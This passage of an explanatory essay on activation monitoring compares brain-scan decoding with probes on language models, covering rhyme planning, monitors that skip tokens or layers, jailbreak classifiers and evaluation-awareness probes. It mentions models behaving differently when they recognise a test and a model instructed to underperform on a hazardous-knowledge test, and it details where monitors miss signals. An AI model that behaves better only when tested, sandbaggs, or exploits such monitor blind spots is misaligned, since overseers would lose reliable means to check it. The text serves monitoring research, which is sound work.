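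Op de Beeck found that smoothing the images reduced decoding accuracy little, and argued from this that the decoded patterns are coarse. Kamitani and Sawahata (2009), in *Spatial smoothing hurts localization but not information*, replied that this test cannot establish the scale of the patterns. Suppose two voxels have responses a and b, and smoothing turns them into x = 0.75a + 0.25b and y = 0.25a + 0.75b. A linear decoder can recover the first response exactly, since a = 1.5x − 0.5y. Smoothing mixes the fine pattern without erasing it, although it can still change the accuracy when there is noise and limited training data.

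Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues measured the coarse map directly in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns* (2011). They recorded each voxel's preferred orientation and, separately, the direction from the centre of gaze to the part of the visual field that the voxel covers. Across three people, the two correlated at 0.52. They could still decode orientation after averaging voxels that covered similar directions, but the same amount of averaging over random groups reduced accuracy to chance.

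Freeman and colleagues then removed the part of each voxel's response that its place on the map predicted. Accuracy for 16 orientations fell from 54% to 20%, where chance is about 6%. Removing a random component of the same kind left accuracy at 43%. Something besides the map may have contributed to the remaining 20%, but that accuracy was within the range they expected if the map explained everything and measurement noise prevented its complete removal. They estimated that range from only two people, so a small contribution from columns could have gone unnoticed.

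Freeman and colleagues also showed why filtering in the other direction can mislead. Earlier researchers had removed the coarse patterns from the images, found that they could still decode orientation, and concluded that the signal came from the columns. Freeman and colleagues did the same with data on where in the visual field a stimulus appeared, and they could still decode its position, which doesn't depend on irregular columns. The map of the visual field reverses abruptly at the border of V1, so it contains high frequencies as well as low ones.

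The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same result. Kamitani and Tong trained decoders on one day and tested them 31 and 40 days later with almost no loss of accuracy, which they took as evidence that the voxels' biases were stable. Freeman and colleagues thought the result made the column explanation unlikely, because small biases from the sampling of columns should change between sessions, while a broad map should stay nearly the same.

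Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013), in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, tried to design stimuli that the coarse map could not distinguish. They scanned 18 people using 2 mm voxels. They used ordinary gratings and pairs of spirals. The lines in each spiral are tilted 45° from the direction of the centre everywhere, clockwise in one and anticlockwise in the other, so a preference for lines pointing towards the centre cannot distinguish them. They also cut both kinds of stimulus into 36 tiles and swapped half between the two members of each pair, which made the members look alike overall. Chance accuracy for decoding was 50%.

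| Stimulus pair | Accuracy in V1 |
|---|---|
| Gratings | 77% |
| Spirals | 69% |
| Gratings with swapped tiles | 64% |
| Spirals with swapped tiles | 62% |

The lower accuracy for spirals suggests that the coarse map contributes to decoding, but the map can't explain all of it. Alink and colleagues found a preference for vertical lines, which could separate the ordinary spirals. They found no significant preference of that kind for the swapped spirals, yet decoding still worked. Subtracting the average activity of each of 36 patches of V1 didn't significantly change accuracy either, but this is weaker evidence for columns, given Freeman and colleagues' demonstration with position.

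### The edge of the stimulus

Carlson suggested in 2014 that the coarse signal might come from the edge of the grating. An endless grating contains a single orientation. Cutting it off at an edge adds others, much as cutting a pure tone short adds other frequencies. The mixture depends on the angle between the stripes and the edge. Neurons near the edge respond to this mixture, so their total response can vary with the grating's orientation even when every preferred orientation is equally common among them.

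*Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* (Roth, Heeger and Merriam, 2018) tested this idea with a model and with 13 people. In the model, each simulated voxel added up the responses for all orientations equally, so it had no built-in preference. Gratings inside a ring still produced a preference for lines pointing towards the centre. The model also predicted that viewing the gratings through a mask of concentric rings would produce the same preference, and that a mask of wedges would rotate it by 90°.

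The scans confirmed the prediction. Roth and colleagues trained a decoder on gratings behind one mask and tested it on gratings behind the other. Its accuracy fell below chance, which meant its errors were systematic. When they shifted the orientation labels by 90°, it became almost as accurate as a decoder trained and tested on the same mask. If the signal came from columns, it should be stronger in smaller voxels, because each mixes fewer columns, but reducing the voxels from 2 mm to 0.9 mm did not change the result. Smoothing the edges doesn't solve the problem, because any change in contrast has the same effect. The grey lines between Alink and colleagues' tiles also change the contrast, so they may account for some of the decoding of swapped stimuli.

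*Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* used a large set of responses to natural scenes and found a preference for lines pointing towards the centre that the stimulus edge could not explain. Olman (2025), in *Orientation columns in V1 cannot be detected with fMRI*, scanned 16 people with 0.6 mm voxels and got high-quality data from 13. Individual voxels showed no orientation preference that held up in both halves of a session, but the coarse preference was reliable. The evidence now strongly favours coarse signals, some from the stimulus edge and some from V1 itself, as the main source of orientation decoding at ordinary resolutions. Columns may still contribute a little, but twenty years of work has not isolated their contribution.

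### What survived the dispute

The finding that the voxels contained information about orientation still holds. Kamitani and Tong also showed people two overlapping gratings and decoded which one they were attending to. Haynes and Rees flashed gratings so briefly between other images that people guessed their orientation at chance (50.3% correct), while a decoder of V1 activity reached about 57%. Roth and colleagues note that both results hold whether the signal is coarse or fine. The second result also shows that a decoder can find information the person cannot use for the task.

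Successful decoding therefore shows that a reading contains information, but not where or at what scale the system encodes it. A probe that detects deception at layer 40 of a language model may be picking up the result of a computation in layer 20, or some side effect of the text.

The source of a monitor's signal can matter even to an overseer who only cares whether the monitor works, because an accurate monitor can fail when conditions change. Roth and colleagues' decoder was accurate with the original mask around the gratings but did worse than guessing when the mask changed. Testing it on more gratings behind the original mask would not have exposed the problem.

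### Tokens and layers have no safe spacing

The analogy with brain scans holds only in part. A voxel blends the activity of many neighbouring neurons, while an activation comes from a single token at a single layer. Strict aliasing is practically impossible in fMRI, but it can easily occur when a monitor skips tokens, because no blur removes fast patterns first. Attention partly compensates by copying information to later tokens, so the 30% chance of catching a 3-token burst applies only to information that stays at its original tokens.

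A monitor that reads every token misses no faster pattern between them, because tokens are the smallest units of the text. Probes take little enough compute to run on every token. Skipping tokens makes more sense for someone who wants to store activations for later study, since the residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B takes up 1.3 megabytes per token across all layers at two bytes per number.

The Nyquist limit can be used to work out how many tokens such an archive could safely skip, but only if the fastest pattern is known. In *Language Through a Prism* (2020), Tamkin and colleagues studied how quickly activations change in BERT, an early language model. They treated each neuron's activations across a text as a sum of cosine waves and filtered out the fast or the slow ones. The fast waves carried more information about part of speech, which changes from word to word, and the slow waves carried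 more about topic, which shifts gradually. An archive of every tenth token might therefore be adequate for studying topics but useless for studying grammar.

More recent work uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains them to produce features that stay similar from one token to the next. When four unrelated texts were joined together, different features became active for different texts and stayed fairly steady within each. Some remained active after their text ended, which suggests the model was still carrying the earlier context.

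Such results don't establish a safe spacing, because the training rewards smoothness. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates smoothness produced by the method from smoothness in the activations by measuring a feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's whole activation. Its slow features look smooth because the method accumulates them over time. Before this step, they are jumpier than those of the comparison autoencoders. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) avoids the issue by first averaging the activations over a whole span, which captures what characterises the span but hides when anything happened within it.

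*Priors in Time* (2025) splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new at the current token. Sparse readings may be enough to follow the predictable part when it changes slowly. The new part can be different at every token, so an archive that keeps only every tenth token's activations would miss a plan that exists at a single token nine times out of ten.

Layers are even less like samples of a smooth signal, since each has its own weights and can compute something the previous layer did not. A probe at layer 50 can often read what layer 20 wrote. But if layer 41 writes a result and layer 45 cancels it, probes at layers 40 and 50 may both miss it.

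## Rhyme planning: a state that may exist at one token

The best-known candidate for a plan that exists at a single token comes from rhyming verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised this line word by word and found a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and composed a line that leads there.

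To find out which, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. This is a dictionary of features, much like a sparse autoencoder's, that approximates the outputs of the model's MLP blocks with a few active features at a time. Features for the sound of the rhyme were active on the token "it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active only on the newline that ends the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

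A feature can be active without affecting anything, so Lindsey and colleagues also changed these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed along with its last word. In a position sweep, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green" at one token at a time, and this affected the end of the line only when they did it at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a word in this way made the model end its line on that word 70% of the time. For example, a couplet about moonlight ended with "the path of a lone white rabbit".

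One token is enough to hold such a plan, because later tokens can retrieve it from the newline's stored keys and values. A monitor that skips the newline may therefore miss the plan, even if it reads later tokens.

However, Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the dictionary lacked features for the other words, or the model doesn't always plan. Their sweep covers only one poem. Haiku's weights are not public, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on it, and the follow-up work uses open models.

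### Decodable at the newline, used elsewhere

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, set two standards for a residual stream vector that may hold a plan.

- It is a planning-compatible representation if a probe can predict the coming rhyme word from it substantially better than from other positions.
- It is a causally active planning site if replacing it with the vector from a run with a different rhyme substantially redirects the line towards that rhyme.

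Ma and Rui applied both standards to 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets and let each model complete the second lines. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the model's rhyme word and tested them on the other 200. The rhyme word came eight tokens after the newline on average. In ordinary text, probes predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, probes did far better than that at the newline and at the last word of the first line, but their accuracy was much lower on the tokens of the second line.

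The newline's advantage grows with model size. In Gemma-3, the largest gap in accuracy between the newline and the next token rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8B but clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

Ma and Rui tested patching on five pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They ran the model on one line, replaced its activations at a single token with those from the other, and sampled 20 completions per pair. In one patched run on the "fright" line, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The table shows how often the completion rhymed with the other first line when they patched a token at all layers.

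| Model | Newline more decodable than the next token? | Rhyme changed by patching the last word | Rhyme changed by patching the newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Yes | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 76% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | No clear difference | 53% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | 75% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No clear difference | 79% | 0% |

Gemma-3-27B is the only model whose newline meets both standards. In Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and the smaller Gemma-3 models, a probe can decode the rhyme at the newline, but patching it has almost no effect. Five pairs of lines is a small sample, and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs even at the best single layer of Gemma-3-27B. Still, the gap between 67% and 2% is too large for sampling error to explain.

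The rhyme can be decodable at the newline even if the model doesn't use it there. The newline token attends to the words before it, so its activations contain the information that the line ended in "fright". A probe trained on couplets can learn that "night" often follows "fright" and predict "night" from those activations. The tokens of the second line can meanwhile attend to "fright" directly, without using the information at the newline.

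Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme information copied to the newline. Patching the last word changes the rhyme in the early layers but loses most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the newline starts to change the rhyme. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which copy the rhyme from the last word to the newline. Giving the newline only what these heads would have copied from the other rhyme word redirected 57% of lines, compared with 63% for replacing the newline's entire vector at the best layer. Patching the heads one at a time had no measurable effect.

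The high rates for the last word are weaker evidence of planning than they look. Replacing everything the model computed at "fright" with what it computes at "fear" is nearly the same as changing the word in the prompt. A model that can rhyme should change its rhyme in response, whether it selects the rhyme early or only at the last moment, using the earlier word.

### Steering in larger open models

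Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found a similar pattern when they steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of 85 lines from one rhyme family, such as lines ending in words that rhyme with "pain", and subtracted the average for another family. They then added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token of a new poem. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The two studies agree on Gemma 3 27B, but Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2.

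A sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma2 9B is a possible example of a state at one token. The feature is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the newline after a first line that ends in such a word. It is inactive on the newline after the second line, where no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but not on the newline after the first line, which is consistent with the failure of newline steering in that model.

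Maar and colleagues also tested whether the models choose the earlier words of a line to lead to its rhyme. They took a finished second line, removed its last word, and had the model complete it without seeing the first line. One such line was "And stood for years, enduring every", which had originally ended in "trick". In all the models, the completions belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. Steering towards a different rhyme also changed the middle of the line, so that the new rhyme fitted about as well as the old one had.

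Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found less of this in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They separate forward planning, in which a representation of a future word causes the model to produce it, from backward planning, in which that representation also shapes the words leading up to it. They suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those of another rhyme. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is substantial, since the 14B model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without steering. But the lines written under steering did not prepare for the new rhyme. When they removed the last word and kept steering, the model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after the steered line than after the original one.

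The mechanism they traced explains why. The rhyme information stays at the end of the first line, and the model makes little use of it while writing most of the second. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line ending direct attention back to the first line, and the rhyme features appear in the second line only after that. In a minority of couplets, the larger models also activated a feature for a specific word early enough to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

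The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but these heads make a significant difference at only a few positions, usually late in the line. A model that retrieves its rhyme two or three words before the end can still write "sun and rain" where it would have written "every trick", so it may pass the completion test without planning the whole line.

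### In small models, a push on the next word

The closest attempts to repeat Anthropic's sweep used much smaller models. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B a four-line poem that stops one word short of its end. The third line ends in "about", so Jacopin suppressed features for words like "out" and injected one for "around" at each token in turn. Injecting at the last token of the prompt raised the probability of "around" to 0.457, while injecting at any other token left it at about five in a hundred million. The effect peaked at the last token in 95 of 136 pairs of a prompt and an injected rhyme.

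The first version of the study presented this as a replication of Haiku's planning site, a claim the revised version corrects. Haiku's site is the newline, several words before the rhyme. The effective token in Gemma 2 2B comes immediately before the rhyme word, where an injected feature can directly influence the model's next word.

Jacopin followed this up in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a stress test of four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six open feature dictionaries. It reanalysed 444 pairs, including the original 136. The effect exceeded ten times the background level in 247 of them, and all 247 peaked at the last token. The 41 pairs in Gemma 2 2B that had peaked elsewhere never reached that level.

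Random features injected at the last token also promoted their own words, though far more weakly. A sweep that peaks right before the output therefore shows where injection affects the output most, which may not be where the model selected its rhyme. The absence of any effect at the newline is more informative, but these prompts left only one word to write, so the model had no line to plan.

The stress test therefore also ended the prompt at the newline and had the models write the whole last line. Over 8,640 lines, steering at the newline strongly affected the next word but had no reliable effect on the rhyme. With one of the Gemma dictionaries, 703 out of 720 lines began with "around". A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about". The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme group rose from 21 to 38, but that count includes lines that merely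 repeat "around". Among lines without that word, the number fell from 17 to zero.

### Size, position or the dictionary?

Jacopin estimates that Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models in the stress test, so size is an obvious possible explanation. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B the same line about the carrot. The model generated "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and features for "habit" affected the result only at the final token before the word, which looks like improvisation.

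Small models can plan in easier cases, though. When Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 models complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14B model wrote "an" partly because features for "accountant" were already active. The 4B and 8B models often wrote "a", but boosting the same kind of feature corrected many of these errors. Nainani and colleagues also report that Gemma 2 2B plans in some programming tasks. In one, suppressing a feature for a later "1" made the model close a bracket instead of writing a comma. This is weaker evidence, since the early bracket could by itself have prevented the "1" from appearing.

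Size also can't explain the results for larger models. Gemma2 9B uses the newline token, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B don't. In those two models, the rhyme information seems to stay at the last word of the first line until later tokens retrieve it. Whether this counts as a plan depends partly on the definition, because the information is little more than the sound of a word already in the text.

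A third possibility is that the small models hold a plan at the newline in a form that the feature dictionaries cannot show. The dictionaries in the stress test had at most 2.5 million features, and Jacopin selected features that directly promote a rhyming word. This method favours features that act right before the output, so it could miss a plan that is more abstract or spread over many features. In an earlier study, Jacopin concluded that planning was visible only with a dictionary, after six other methods failed to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B. The revised version of that study limits the claim to the six methods tested, since Maar and colleagues had steered rhymes without a dictionary.

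Patching avoids the problem because it replaces the whole vector, whatever form the plan takes. For the stress test, Jacopin built pairs of poems for Gemma 2 2B that are identical up to the last word of the third line. When he replaced the newline's activations at every layer with those from the other poem, 11 of 1,260 lines took the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the patch. That difference is within the range of chance. The smallest effect the experiment could detect was 1.4% of lines. Because Gemma 2 2B kept to the expected rhyme in only about 28% of lines, the newline could still be responsible for up to roughly a twentieth of its rhymes.

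The newline vectors differed between the paired poems, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925 (1 would mean they point in the same direction). So the newline vector contained information about which word had ended the line, but this information had no detectable effect on the rhyme. Ma and Rui also found information in far larger models that could be decoded but was not used.

Patching can miss a plan that the model stores twice. Maar and colleagues blocked attention in Gemma3 27B to the last word, to the newline, or to both. Blocking both ruined the rhymes, but the model still planned well when only one was blocked. In such a model, changing one copy may have little effect because the other is still there. A second copy is unlikely to explain the results for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. In those models, patching the last word redirected the rhyme even in late layers, after the newline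 had had ample opportunity to copy the original rhyme. If that copy had mattered, the line should have kept the original rhyme.

The dictionary explanation is therefore weak for the open models whose newlines researchers have patched. Gemma 2 2B most likely improvises its rhymes, and most of the larger models look back to the rhyme word. The question remains open for the half of Haiku's poems where Lindsey and colleagues found no planned word. Anthropic could test this by patching the newline in those poems.

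### What a monitor would have seen

Suppose a user supplies the first line and its newline, and the model writes the second line. One monitor reads activations only at the last token of the prompt, and another reads them only at the tokens the model generates.

| Model | Last prompt token (the newline) | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Candidate rhyme words in about half of the poems, which affect the line | Effects of the plan on the wording, then features promoting "rabbit" just before it |
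| Gemma 3 27B | The coming rhyme, which the model uses | Much weaker evidence of the rhyme than at the newline |
| Gemma2 9B | The coming rhyme, which the model uses | The rhyme arriving mostly towards the end of the line |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | The coming rhyme, in a copy the model hardly uses | Much weaker evidence of the rhyme than at the newline |
| Gemma 2 2B | A trace of the word that ended the previous line | Features for the rhyme word taking effect just before it |

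An overseer who only wants to predict the rhyme could use the newline in Qwen3-32B almost as well as in Gemma 3 27B, as long as the copy there matches the rhyme the model goes on to write. The copy would stop matching if something changed the rhyme at its source. When Ma and Rui patched the last word of the "fright" line in a late layer of Qwen3-32B, the newline's earlier layers still held the trace of "fright". A probe on those layers would have predicted "night" even when the model went on to rhyme with "fear".

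If the model writes a longer poem by itself, it generates the later newlines. A monitor that reads every generated token would therefore include them, but the Gemini probes would not, because they read only the user's input. The monitor also has to read the newline late enough in the network. In Gemma 3 27B, the five heads copy the rhyme to the newline in layers 28 and 30 of 62, so a probe at layer 20 would miss the copy that the model uses.

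## Layer choice: a jailbreak classifier, an evaluation-awareness probe and an error predictor

Ma and Rui identified which layers bring the rhyme to the newline in Gemma 3 27B by tracing the attention heads that copy it. People who build monitors rarely have this kind of information, so they either test every layer and keep the best one or read all the layers together.

### A probe on every layer at once

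Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, read all the layers together in a system that protects Anthropic's models from jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get harmful help from a model despite its safeguards, in this case help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe scores every token of a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4, including the model's reply. Its input at token t is the activations of all L layers, joined end to end:

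z_t = w·[h(t, 1); h(t, 2); …; h(t, L)] + b.

In a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B, this probe would have 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 weights and need about 1.3 million arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Reading every residual stream vector in the grid therefore still takes very little compute.

To compare probes, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 conversations in which hired testers had tried to jailbreak a model. None of these testers had contributed to the training data. They set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. An attack counted as successful if the model gave a harmful answer and the probe never flagged it.

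When the probe read all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. More attacks succeeded with every smaller set, and performance fell as the probe read fewer layers. If the rate is based on all 7,000 conversations, 1.4% is about 100 attacks, so a gap of a few tenths of a percentage point between two sets could be due to chance, but a consistent decline across several sets is less likely to be.

The all-layer probe nearly matched a full language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, fine-tuned as a classifier, and beat another classifier about a third the size. But it flagged more of the harmless scientific requests.

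### One label for a thousand tokens

The training method matters as well as the layers. Each training conversation has a single label, but the probe has to score every token so that it can stop a harmful answer partway through. Suppose two conversations share the same harmless opening and only one turns harmful later. With an ordinary loss function, the opening counts as harmful in one conversation and harmless in the other, so the probe minimizes the loss by giving the opening a 50% chance of being harmful.

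Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score s_t. They then weight each token's loss by how harmful the probe thinks the text is:

total loss = the sum over tokens of a_t × loss_t, where a_t = exp(s_t/τ) / [the sum of exp(s/τ) over all tokens].

Here loss_t is −log of the probability that the probe gives to the conversation's label, and τ is 1. Suppose that in a harmful conversation the probe scores the first 900 tokens at −4 and the last 100 at +4. Without the weights, the average loss is 3.62, and nearly all of it comes from the first 900 tokens. Training would then raise their scores, although they are harmless. With the weights, those tokens get only 0.3% of the total weight and the loss is 0.03, so training changes their scores little. In a harmless conversation, a burst of high scores gets most of the weight, so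 training lowers those scores.

Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. The deployed version of the probe replaces the sliding window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number.

The full system combines a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% extra compute.

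Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on this system, compared with five in 569,000 on an earlier two-stage system without a probe. At the earlier rate, we would expect about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so this is little evidence that the probe made the system harder to break. The new system more clearly reduces compute, adding about an eighth as much as the earlier one.

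### Why more layers might help

Cunningham and colleagues don't test why joining layers helps, but the structure of the residual stream suggests some reasons. A linear probe on joined layers adds up one score per layer. If K layers carry the same signal equally strongly, and the noise in any two of their scores has correlation r, then averaging multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by

√(K / (1 + (K − 1)r)).

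If every layer has the same signal and noise levels, averaging probe scores over 80 layers improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 1.41 when the correlation between layers' noise is 0.5, but only 1.05 when it is 0.9. Neighbouring layers share most of their content because each one adds to the same running vector, so averaging alone may not help much.

A joined probe can also subtract one layer's activations from another's. If it gives weights u to layer ℓ and −u to layer ℓ−1, the shared content cancels and only u·(output of layer ℓ) remains, so the probe reads what layer ℓ added without the accumulated output of earlier layers. A joined probe could also detect a result that a later layer erases. Different jailbreaks may also be easiest to detect at different layers, in which case no single layer would suit them all.

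Adding neighbouring layers seems to help less. Subhnil and colleagues compared probes on 2, 3, 5 and 8 adjacent layers around layer 23 of two Qwen3 models. Adding the third layer improved the prediction of failed attempts by less than the width of the confidence interval. The formula predicts a small gain like this when r is high, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison with the jailbreak probe.

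Joining layers also gives the probe many more weights to fit. Cunningham and colleagues could fit them because they had a large training set, which another classifier had labelled. Researchers with only a few examples usually choose a single layer, though some lie detectors learn which layers and tokens to attend to.

### Detecting whether a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use. One outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

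Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this distinction in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built their probe from only 16 pairs of prompts, which differ only in whether they suggest a real user or an evaluator. At each layer, they subtracted the average last-token activation for one kind of prompt from the average for the other. The resulting direction is the probe for that layer, and a prompt's score is how far its last-token activation points in that direction.

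Heidari and colleagues tested the probes on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and 100 from WildChat. They repeated this with ten different samples. In every model, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5. But the result depended heavily on the layer. At several layers, especially in the two Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the probe tended to score real conversations as more test-like than the tests.

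A probe that scores below chance may still be picking up the relevant information. Reversing the sign of a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 would raise its AUROC to 0.7. But the overseer has to know which sign to use before seeing the labels.

On Nvidia's Nemotron 49B, the last-token probe reached an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers but fell to chance in the later ones. When Heidari and colleagues averaged the scores over all tokens, the middle and late layers separated the two kinds of prompt again, but in reverse, with an AUROC of about 0.3. They had set the threshold on other benchmarks, where the direction pointed the opposite way, so the probe's accuracy on MASK was worse than guessing. A monitor could not have used this signal safely. The same reversal happened to Roth and colleagues' brain decoder when they changed the mask around the gratings.

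The early signal at the last token also calls for caution. After only a few layers, that token has had little chance to gather more than simple features of the prompt, and MASK and WildChat differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues reasonably argue that the direction is unlikely to be based on such features because they built it from matched training pairs. But a direction built this way can still respond to other differences in the test prompts.

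### The best layer for one model and one dataset

In an earlier study, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used six sets of training examples to build probes at each of the 80 layers of a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, making 480 probes in all. For each training set, they kept the probe from the layer that did best on a benchmark of prompts from tests and from real use. The four best probes came from layers 23 and 24, with AUROCs from 0.794 to 0.829.

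Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the distinction most clearly in these fairly early layers, and cite a probe at layer 71 that reached only 0.642. But layer 71 was the best layer for that probe's training set, so no earlier layer did better with the same examples. The low score may come from the examples rather than the depth. Comparing layers requires holding the training set fixed and looking at the scores across all layers.

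The best layer for detecting the same property can differ greatly between models, so a layer number from one model is a poor guide to another. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), a probe for the same distinction did best at layer 63 of a different model, with an AUROC of 0.814.

The choice of layer may carry over better between versions of one model. Heidari and colleagues compared the Olmo models at four stages of training. The probe directions were almost identical at the three stages after initial pretraining, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. A probe built on the base model might need rebuilding after the first round of fine-tuning, but not necessarily after later rounds.

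### Scores, statements and steering

If the probe tracks how a model interprets its situation, its score might predict when the model mentions being tested. Heidari and colleagues had each model write three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. GPT-5.4 then rated each answer from 0 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 3 (the model changed its answer because of that awareness). At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0.

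They compared the ratings with the probe scores using Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no consistent relationship. The correlation's absolute value stayed below 0.19 across all models and layers. In four of the six models, the probe's strongest correlation was weaker than the best random direction's.

This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because so few answers scored above 0. If a share p of answers score above 0, even a perfect probe can reach a correlation of only about √(3p(1 − p)). That limit is 0.39 for Qwen3-32B, where 5.3% of answers scored above 0, and 0.07 for Nemotron, where 0.17% did. Qwen3-32B's correlation of 0.188 corresponds to an AUROC of at most 0.74 for picking out the answers that mention testing, compared with 0.67 for the best random direction. All the prompts also came from the same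 benchmark, so the probe had to rank tests against other tests, which is harder than separating tests from ordinary conversations.

The rating itself is uncertain. A second version of the judge, with a looser definition and a scale of 0 to 100, gave scores above 0 to more than half of the answers from the fine-tuned Olmo models. In most of the extra cases, the model reasoned about a role or an instruction and did not mention a test.

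Steering had a clearer effect. Heidari and colleagues added the probe direction to the activations of four models, at strengths up to the average length of an activation. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and some settings produced empty answers. Adding the direction can therefore make some models talk about being tested, but the additions were large, so these results don't establish that the direction's normal value has the same effect. Heidari and colleagues also didn't compare steering with random directions, as they did for their probes and correlations.

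Nguyen and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they steered a different behaviour. They told Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probe recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while telling the model that it was deployed recovered 83%. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder recovered at most 25%, and even a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%. The model had been explicitly told to fail, so its answers may not have depended on whether it judged this to be a test.

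### A signal that no layer kept

A layer sweep can also fail to find any useful layer. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the independent researcher Carmichael tested whether probes can predict a model's errors better than the model's own confidence can. The study measures error as token loss, which is −log of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and confidence as the probability the model gave to the token it considered most likely.

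An unsure model tends to have a high loss, so a probe can predict loss just by reading confidence from the activations. This would add nothing for a monitor, which can get the confidence from the model's output. Carmichael therefore uses a partial correlation. The method ranks the tokens by probe score, loss and confidence, then removes from the first two rankings whatever a linear fit on confidence can predict. The correlation between the remainders is the partial correlation. With one control c, it is

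ρ(x, y | c) = [ρ(x, y) − ρ(x, c)ρ(y, c)] / √[(1 − ρ(x, c)²)(1 − ρ(y, c)²)].

For example, suppose a probe correlates at 0.5 with loss and −0.5 with confidence, and loss and confidence correlate at −0.7. The probe's partial correlation with loss, controlling for confidence, is then 0.15/0.62, or about 0.24. Carmichael also controls for the length of the activation vector, which made little difference in GPT-2.

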